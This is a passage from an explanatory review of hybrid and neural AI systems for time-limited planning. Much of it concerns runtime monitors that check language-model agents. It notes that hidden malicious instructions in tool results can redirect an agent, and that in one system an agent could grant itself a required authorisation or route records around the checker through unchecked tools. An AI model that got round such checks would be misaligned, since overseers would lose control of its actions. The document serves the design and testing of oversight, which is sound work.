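The mathematics olympiad is a popular example in this debate because Google DeepMind has attempted it with both hybrid and neural systems. In 2024 it used two hybrids: AlphaProof, which wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts only valid steps, and AlphaGeometry 2, which combined a language model with a symbolic geometry engine. Google DeepMind reported that together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. In 2025 an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold.

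The difference in time was even greater. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each. After people translated the problems into formal language, the hybrid systems solved one within minutes but took up to three days on the others. Gemini finished within the contest's time limit and needed no translation. If late proofs had earned no points, just as a late answer is no use to the spill crew, the hybrid systems would have scored much lower.

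This shows that a language model can reach that standard without a formal checker. It doesn't show that dropping the checker caused the improvement, because the problems were different and the model came after another year of development. The checker also made proofs easier to verify, which the score doesn't measure. A computer can confirm a Lean proof in moments, whereas expert graders had to read Gemini's proofs to check them.

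### Whether a model that runs its own code is a hybrid

Google DeepMind's 2025 result and the planning scores came from models working without outside tools, but many chatbots can write and run programs. Such a chatbot is a hybrid system under Chiatti and colleagues' broad definition, which covers any program that a language model uses as a tool. The same model would then count as hybrid only when the tool is switched on. NeSTR would not qualify because no program applies the rules, although its developers call it neuro-symbolic.

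One objection to calling the chatbot a hybrid is that the model writes the rules it uses, so if it misunderstands the deadline, its program will contain the same mistake. The model may also answer without running any code. A checker that engineers wrote and tested beforehand has neither problem.

A code tool doesn't always help. Wang and Dong (2026), in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, asked models to find every date that fits a set of clues, such as a weekday, a zodiac year and a historical event. Without tools, GPT-5 solved 55.3% of the puzzles, and 84.7% when the clues gave explicit dates instead of events. Letting it run code lowered its score on the original puzzles, both with and without web search. GPT-4.1 did benefit from code when it could also search the web. The main difficulty was establishing the dates of the events, which the model must supply before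 a program can calculate with them.

Code works better when there is time to test it in advance. In Murray, Dervovic and colleagues' *GenePlan* (2026), a language model repeatedly writes and improves Python programs that plan for one type of task, guided by how short their plans are on a range of examples. The finished programs scored 0.91, compared with 0.93 for leading planners and 0.64 for a language model prompted to reason step by step. They took about half a second per task, and developing them with GPT-4o cost $1.82 for each type of task. The language model takes no part once a program is finished, so the running system is purely symbolic.

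In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, an earlier paper by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, the language model writes Python functions that estimate how far a situation is from the goal, and a planner uses the estimates to decide what to explore first. A bad estimate can slow the search or keep it from finishing, but it can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner itself applies the rules for each action.

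All of these systems are hybrid at some stage, so the label is little help in deciding how far to trust them. An engineer would learn more by asking what happens when the model makes a mistake. A mistake slows the heuristic planner down, but it can make a chatbot that writes and runs its own code give a wrong deadline with no warning.

### What predicts an advantage

The number of steps in a problem is a good predictor of whether a solver will help, but solvers now start to help only on much longer problems. With GPT-4, a solver added around 12 points on five-step problems. With the models of 2025, it added almost nothing on five-step problems but 14 points on problems of 14 to 17 steps. Those figures may already overstate the benefit of solvers, since the strongest models in the planning study wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps.

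Building the rules of time into a symbolic module helps much less than it used to. *QSTRBench* (2026) includes 195 questions on Allen's interval algebra. In three runs, GPT-5.2 answered 193, 193 and 192 of them correctly. Six of its seven errors concerned which relations can turn into one another through a small change in the intervals. Only one concerned how relations combine, which scheduling mostly needs. Code with a correct table of the relations would make no errors, but that would be a very small improvement.

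The performance of hybrid systems still depends on how explicit the facts are. Better models translate more accurately, which helps hybrid systems too, but a solver can't use a fact that nobody has written down. A hybrid is therefore most likely to outperform a neural system when the facts come from a database or a clock, and least likely when they depend on what a reader would take for granted.

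Weak models gain more from symbolic modules than strong ones do, as happened with STAIR and, in a different setting, with Agent-C. Symbolic modules therefore become less valuable to the best models each year. But a system with a tight deadline may have to use a small, fast model, and its engineers should compare the hybrid with that model instead of the best one available.

Detecting failures is the task in which better models have done least to replace symbolic modules. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 planning tasks, and without a checker, a user would have had to examine every plan to find the failures. A stronger model would fail less often, but its wrong plans would be just as hard to spot by eye, while a program like VAL could reject them automatically.

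## What it costs to check time limits outside the model

A program that automatically rejects bad plans usually runs in about a millisecond or less. Handling a rejection takes far longer, because the model then has to produce another answer. Much of the remaining burden is engineering work, because people have to write the rules correctly, connect them to real events, deal with late messages and keep everything up to date.

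### Running the check

Three systems from 2026 provide timings for language-model agents. The first is ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' supervisor. The second is AgenticRV, which lets several different monitors watch the same agent. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents it. The third is for military staff agents that plan medical evacuations and supply convoys. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules on place, time and message content, including one that allows an hour for evacuating an urgent casualty.

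All the timings come from recent Apple processors. The typical times are medians, except for AgenticRV's, which are averages.

| System | What the timing covers | Typical time | 99% of checks finish within |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent, 1 rule | The check | 0.005 ms | 0.012 ms |
| ContrAgent, 43 rules | The check | 0.592 ms | 1.380 ms |
| Defence staff framework | The check | 0.005 ms | 0.013 ms |
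| AgenticRV, no monitor | A whole tool call | 0.298 ms | – |
| AgenticRV, 1 monitor | A whole tool call | 0.574 ms | – |
| AgenticRV, 8 monitors | A whole tool call | 1.167 ms | – |

The monitors in AgenticRV's timing tests did no work, so the timings measure only how long it takes to pass events to them. The first monitor added 0.276 milliseconds, more than 50 times as long as a complete check in the defence framework. In these systems, passing data to a check can therefore take longer than the check itself.

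Using a second AI model as the checker is much slower. In a comparison of defences against malicious instructions hidden in tool results, Xiao and colleagues list about 50 milliseconds per call for a trained classifier and 500 for a language-model filter, while ContrAgent took 0.16 milliseconds.

ContrAgent added 0.135 seconds to a typical customer-service task, and its own checks also account for little of that. The median check on those tasks took 0.097 milliseconds, so it would take about 1,400 checks to add 0.135 seconds. Most of the added time probably came from extra model calls after refusals.

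### Older monitors and their memory

MonPoly, an established monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, needs little memory on some rules. *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020) reports that MonPoly's memory use peaked at 20, 31 and 165 MB in three tests of one rule.

How well a monitor handles long time limits depends on what it stores. *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019) compares MonPoly with two other tools, Aerial and Reelay. On a typical rule, Reelay was 10 to 15 times faster than MonPoly, though much of that gap may come from the tools' different programming languages. The difference in method matters more when events are frequent. For a rule such as "the sensor has reported within the last 20 minutes", MonPoly stores every report in the window. Reelay instead marks the 20 minutes after each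 report as covered and merges overlapping periods, so it stores only one period for a sensor that reports ten times a second.

Reelay also has a weakness with narrow time windows. To check whether something happened between 19 minutes 59 seconds and 20 minutes ago, it marks only one second for each event, and separate events may leave it with hundreds of periods that don't overlap. Aerial divides time into units and slows down as the limit grows, so a 20-minute limit would probably slow it down more if the units were milliseconds rather than minutes.

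### A two-second budget

Suppose an agent has 2 seconds to act. The model takes 1.4 seconds to answer, the check takes 0.001 seconds, and the tool that carries out the action takes 0.2 seconds. These figures are illustrative, but the check time is in line with the measurements above.

| Step | First answer approved | First answer refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Check | 0.001 s | 0.001 s |
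| Model answers again | – | 1.4 s |
| Second check | – | 0.001 s |
| Tool acts | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Total | 1.601 s | 3.002 s |

The check takes 0.05% of the time budget, but a single refusal makes the agent a full second late. If the checker refuses 5% of answers, refusals add only 0.07 seconds on average, but 5% of actions miss the deadline and would still miss it if the check were ten times faster.

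After a refusal, 0.599 seconds remain. The tool and the second check need 0.201 seconds, so a replacement answer has to arrive within 0.398 seconds. A small, fast model might be quick enough, and a preset fallback action certainly would be. The agent could also ask the main model for two ranked choices in its first answer, so that code can test the second immediately if the first fails. For the spill, code could show the model only the crews that can still arrive by minute 20, which prevents any refusal under that rule.

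A language-model filter that takes half a second would exceed this budget even when it approves the answer, because the total would be 2.1 seconds.

### Refusals that save nothing

A mission can fail because the checker correctly refuses an action. Kekatos and colleagues ran 400 simulated missions with a scripted planner that had the travel times but not the rules about sharing casualty records. Without the checker, the planner delivered the record in every mission but broke a rule in 77% of them. With the checker, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85%. In all 60 failed missions, no permitted destination was reachable, so the checker was right to refuse.

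The planner recovered from a refusal in 80.5% of the missions that had one, typically after two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning. Kekatos and colleagues count these missions as successes, but the extra round could have made many of them miss a two-second deadline.

They also tested a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, in 12 missions per condition. The checker blocked an average of 4.6 calls per ordinary mission and 2.4 per mission with a planted malicious instruction. Without the checker, the model broke the rules in only one of the 12 ordinary missions, so blocking most of those calls in ordinary missions probably prevented no harm.

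Outright false alarms seem to be rarer. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded customer-service runs from 23 models, and ContrAgent wrongly blocked fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models. The highest rate for any model was 4.5%. If an agent has no time for a second attempt, even a 1% rate means it misses one deadline in every hundred safe runs.

A correctly written rule can also block too much if the monitor treats a blocked attempt as a permanent violation. Suppose the rule is "never request a report without approval". An agent makes one unapproved request, the checker blocks it, and the monitor moves to "broken". If the checker blocks everything while the monitor is in that state, it will block the next request even if that one has approval. Ferrando avoids this by separating attempts from completed actions and testing only whether the current request is allowed. A dispatch system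 needs the same separation, because otherwise one blocked order for a distant crew could cause an order for the nearer crew to be blocked too.

Some rules aren't worth blocking an action to enforce. In one benchmark, all three customer-service policies forbid an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Xiao and colleagues found that 97% to 99% of the successful runs by Claude 3.7 broke this rule. Blocking those turns would have interrupted nearly all of these successful runs, whereas logging them would have added almost no overhead.

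### Which rules each logic can express

The choice of monitor depends on the kind of rule. The table goes from the simplest to the most demanding.

| Kind of rule | Example | What can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Issue a refund only after a policy check | Linear temporal logic |
| Order, for a particular item | Share a patient's record only after someone authorises sharing that record | First-order temporal logic |
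| Clock time | Arrive within 20 minutes of an alert | Metric temporal logic |
| Clock time, for a particular item | Arrive within 20 minutes of the same alert | Metric first-order temporal logic |
| Count | Make at most two transfers | Linear temporal logic for small fixed limits, otherwise a counter |
| Total | Refund at most £500 in any 24 hours | A running sum that drops old refunds |
| Connection | Keep records away from any route to an unapproved network | A search through the network |

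Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly to check their time rules in evacuation tests, and it found all six violations with no false alarms. DejaVu, a first-order monitor that in its basic form has no time limits, found five. Without clock time, it could not detect the sixth, in which the agent had every clearance but launched the evacuation too late.

Counting is possible in plain temporal logic, but awkward. If $t$ stands for a transfer, "at most two transfers" becomes

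$$\neg F\big(t \wedge X F(t \wedge X F\,t)\big),$$

which rules out a transfer followed by a second and then a third. A limit of 50 would need 51 nested parts. ContrAgent instead keeps a counter and gives the automaton only the result of comparing it with the limit. A total over 24 hours needs more than a counter, because the software has to remember when each refund happened in order to subtract it later.

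ContrAgent can also read the clock time since an earlier event, but Xiao and colleagues leave this feature out of their formal model. AgenticRV's tests set limits in steps instead of clock time. For example, one rule requires an approval within the last six steps. If an engineer filters out some events to save time, those six steps cover a longer period, so an old approval counts as recent.

None of these logics can express general rules about connections. Kekatos and colleagues prove that no single formula in metric first-order temporal logic can test whether a route exists in networks of every size. Engineers could list all the routes in one fixed network, but the list goes out of date as soon as someone opens a new channel. Their framework searches the network again instead of relying on a list.

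### Translating written rules into logic

Language models can draft the formulas, but they often get the meaning wrong. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 897 different formulas at random and put each into English in several ways. Models then translated the English back into formulas, and a translation counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the original. Claude Opus 4.7 got 68% right without examples and 69% with them, and GPT-5.5 got 63% and 67%. Newer models may do better.

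Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. The largest formulas had 80 parts, far more than the spill rule, so a model should do better on rules as small as that one. But these formulas contain no amounts of time, so the scores don't show how well models translate clock constraints. Some of the difficulty came from the English. Reviewers rewrote 29.3% of the model-written paraphrases, which raised average success by 9 to 11 points.

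Results for smaller or more specialised systems are worse, mainly because a formula can be valid without having the right meaning.

| System | Valid formula | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroNL2LTL | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| LTLGuard with Mistral 7B | 92.8% | 38.5% |

*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) also reports automatic checks that a formula can be satisfied and isn't trivially true. 86.2% of the outputs passed all the checks, so at least 58% of the outputs passed but stated a different rule from the one intended. *LTLGuard* (2026) raised Mistral's share of valid formulas from 10% to 92.8%, but the share with the right meaning only from 7.1% to 38.5%. For PDDL, the planning language, Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which models got the meaning right in 24.8% to 34.2% of translations.

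A wrong formula causes no error message. The monitor enforces it as reliably as it would the right one. Suppose a model translates the spill rule as

$$\text{alert} \rightarrow F_{[0,20]}\,\text{on site}$$

and leaves out the $G$ ("at every moment") at the front. The formula now applies only to the first moment in the log. If the log opens with "shift started", no alert occurred at that moment, so the formula is true whatever happens afterwards. The monitor will report "satisfied" all day, even if no crew ever arrives.

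This mistake is easy to make because English sentences often omit "whenever". One of the worked examples that Bayat and colleagues gave the models has the same form, translating "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" without a $G$ at the front. That reading is defensible, but an engineer who wrote the sentence would probably have meant it to apply every time prop_1 holds.

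Their system guards against such errors by turning the formula back into English with fixed templates and asking the user to confirm the translation. The faulty spill rule would become something like "if there is an alert, then someone is on site within 20 minutes", which a busy reader might well approve. Running the monitor on a short log in which the crew arrives late would be a better test, because it would report a violation with the right formula but not with the faulty one.

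### Connecting the rule to real events

Even when a formula is correct, code has to decide which events count for terms such as "on site". A crew could count as on site when they press a button, or when their vehicle comes within 100 metres of the plant. This choice changes the arrival time and can cause as many errors as the logic does. *GinSign* (2025) tested an earlier translator, Lang2LTL, in three settings. Lang2LTL got the logical structure right every time, but when each term also had to match the right item in the system, its accuracy fell to 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue, and 38.8% for a warehouse. Claude Opus 4.7 got 48% of Bayat and colleagues' rules right in a robot-navigation task that also required this matching.

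Checking time limits outside the model takes a modest amount of code. Ferrando selected 17 data fields and wrote about 150 lines to connect one temporal monitor to an agent that handles computer incidents. Kekatos and colleagues needed about 40 new lines to adapt their existing framework from medical evacuation to supply convoys. Neither figure includes the time spent deciding what the terms should mean.

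Small omissions in this code can reverse a verdict. Ferrando's agent had to obtain approval for an incident before sending a report about it. When the events carried the incident's number, the monitors judged all eight requests correctly. Without the number, approval for one incident also allowed a report about another. When the monitor received events from the reporting tool alone, it had no record of any approvals and refused both legitimate reports.

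Kekatos and colleagues found similar faults in their own system. One part of the code filed authorisations under the partner's name and another looked them up by network type, so the checker refused all 33 legitimate requests of one kind. They found this fault with randomly generated tests after their hand-written ones had missed it. Three tools could also place a casualty record somewhere forbidden without going through the check. The agent could grant itself the authorisation that a rule required, until they changed the code to record who had issued it.

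A rule is much easier to connect to what the system does when it refers directly to tool calls. ContrAgent's rules caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the most influential signal with a perfect one, the rules still caught only 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to missing rules.

### Late messages and inaccurate clocks

A monitor also has to handle messages that arrive late or out of order. The tool POLÍMON (Klaedtke, 2024) does this with timestamps and serial numbers. In Klaedtke's example, anyone who issues a ticket must wait more than 100 milliseconds before issuing another. Message 3 reports that Charlie issued a ticket. Messages 5 and 6 arrive next, and by then more than 100 milliseconds have passed with no second ticket reported within the limit. But message 4 is missing, so POLÍMON gives no verdict on Charlie. When message 4 arrives,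 it reports that he issued another ticket 12 milliseconds after the first, and POLÍMON reports the violation.

POLÍMON doesn't always have to wait. Messages 2 and 5 show that Bob issued two tickets 88 milliseconds apart. Nothing in message 4 could change that, so the tool reports his violation immediately.

This caution no longer takes much computing time. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) reported that MonPoly was up to 1,000 times faster than a prototype that handled out-of-order messages. POLÍMON is about as fast as MonPoly on ordered logs, and out-of-order messages slow it only slightly.

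The larger problem is delay. Suppose a "crew on site" message is still in transit at minute 20. A monitor that treats a message it hasn't received as one that was never sent raises a false alarm. If it always waits 30 seconds for late messages, it avoids that false alarm but raises every real one 30 seconds late. Serial numbers reveal a missing message only when a later one arrives. To cover the latest message, the sender can regularly transmit a marker confirming that it has sent everything up to a certain time.

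The choice of tool can add more delay. The version of MonPoly in the 2017 comparison needed to receive messages in order and reported a result only after the time window had passed. If the gas at a school had to stay below a limit for 20 minutes and exceeded it at minute 2, that version would have reported the violation after minute 20, while the prototype would have reported it immediately.

Clock errors reduce the usable time. If two devices' clocks can each be wrong by up to 2 seconds, the measured gap between their events can be wrong by up to 4 seconds. To guarantee the 20-minute limit, the checker must require arrival within 19 minutes and 56 seconds. That hardly matters to a fire crew, but the same error would make a 2-second deadline impossible to check. Klaedtke considers ordinary network time synchronisation good enough unless events occur within a few microseconds of each other.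 For short deadlines, taking both readings from the same clock is safer.

### When models, tools or rules change

The rules need little or no change when the language model is replaced. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks with the same rules. When the rules were in the prompt instead, the switch reduced the share of forbidden tasks blocked from 94% to 45%.

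New tools need more attention because each may offer a way around the check. After finding their three unchecked tools, Kekatos and colleagues wrote a test that tries to put a record somewhere forbidden using every tool that can place one, and passes only if every attempt is refused. Engineers can rerun such a test whenever they add a tool.

Changing a rule while the monitor is running raises a different problem, because the new rule may depend on events the monitor has already discarded. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) gives the example of an office that must notify people within 30 days of processing their data. If the law shortens the limit to 15 days, the monitor can switch at once, since it already stores how long each person has been waiting. Lengthening the limit from 15 to 30 days can fail, because a monitor for the 15-day rule may record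 only that the limit has passed, and not whether the delay was 16 days or 40.

A new kind of rule can fail in the same way. Suppose the office must now send each notification within 30 days of the previous one. The old monitor did not need to store notifications that nobody was waiting for, so engineers have to replay the old log, if they kept it.

Hublet and colleagues prove that a program can always decide whether a switch is safe for the past-time rules they study. In the worst case, this is as hard as checking plans with branches for rules about order alone, and with continuous time the computation needed grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Engineers can do this analysis before the change takes effect. They can skip it when a new limit applies only to new events, as with the longer tribunal deadlines, because the new monitor can start empty while the old one finishes its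 open cases.
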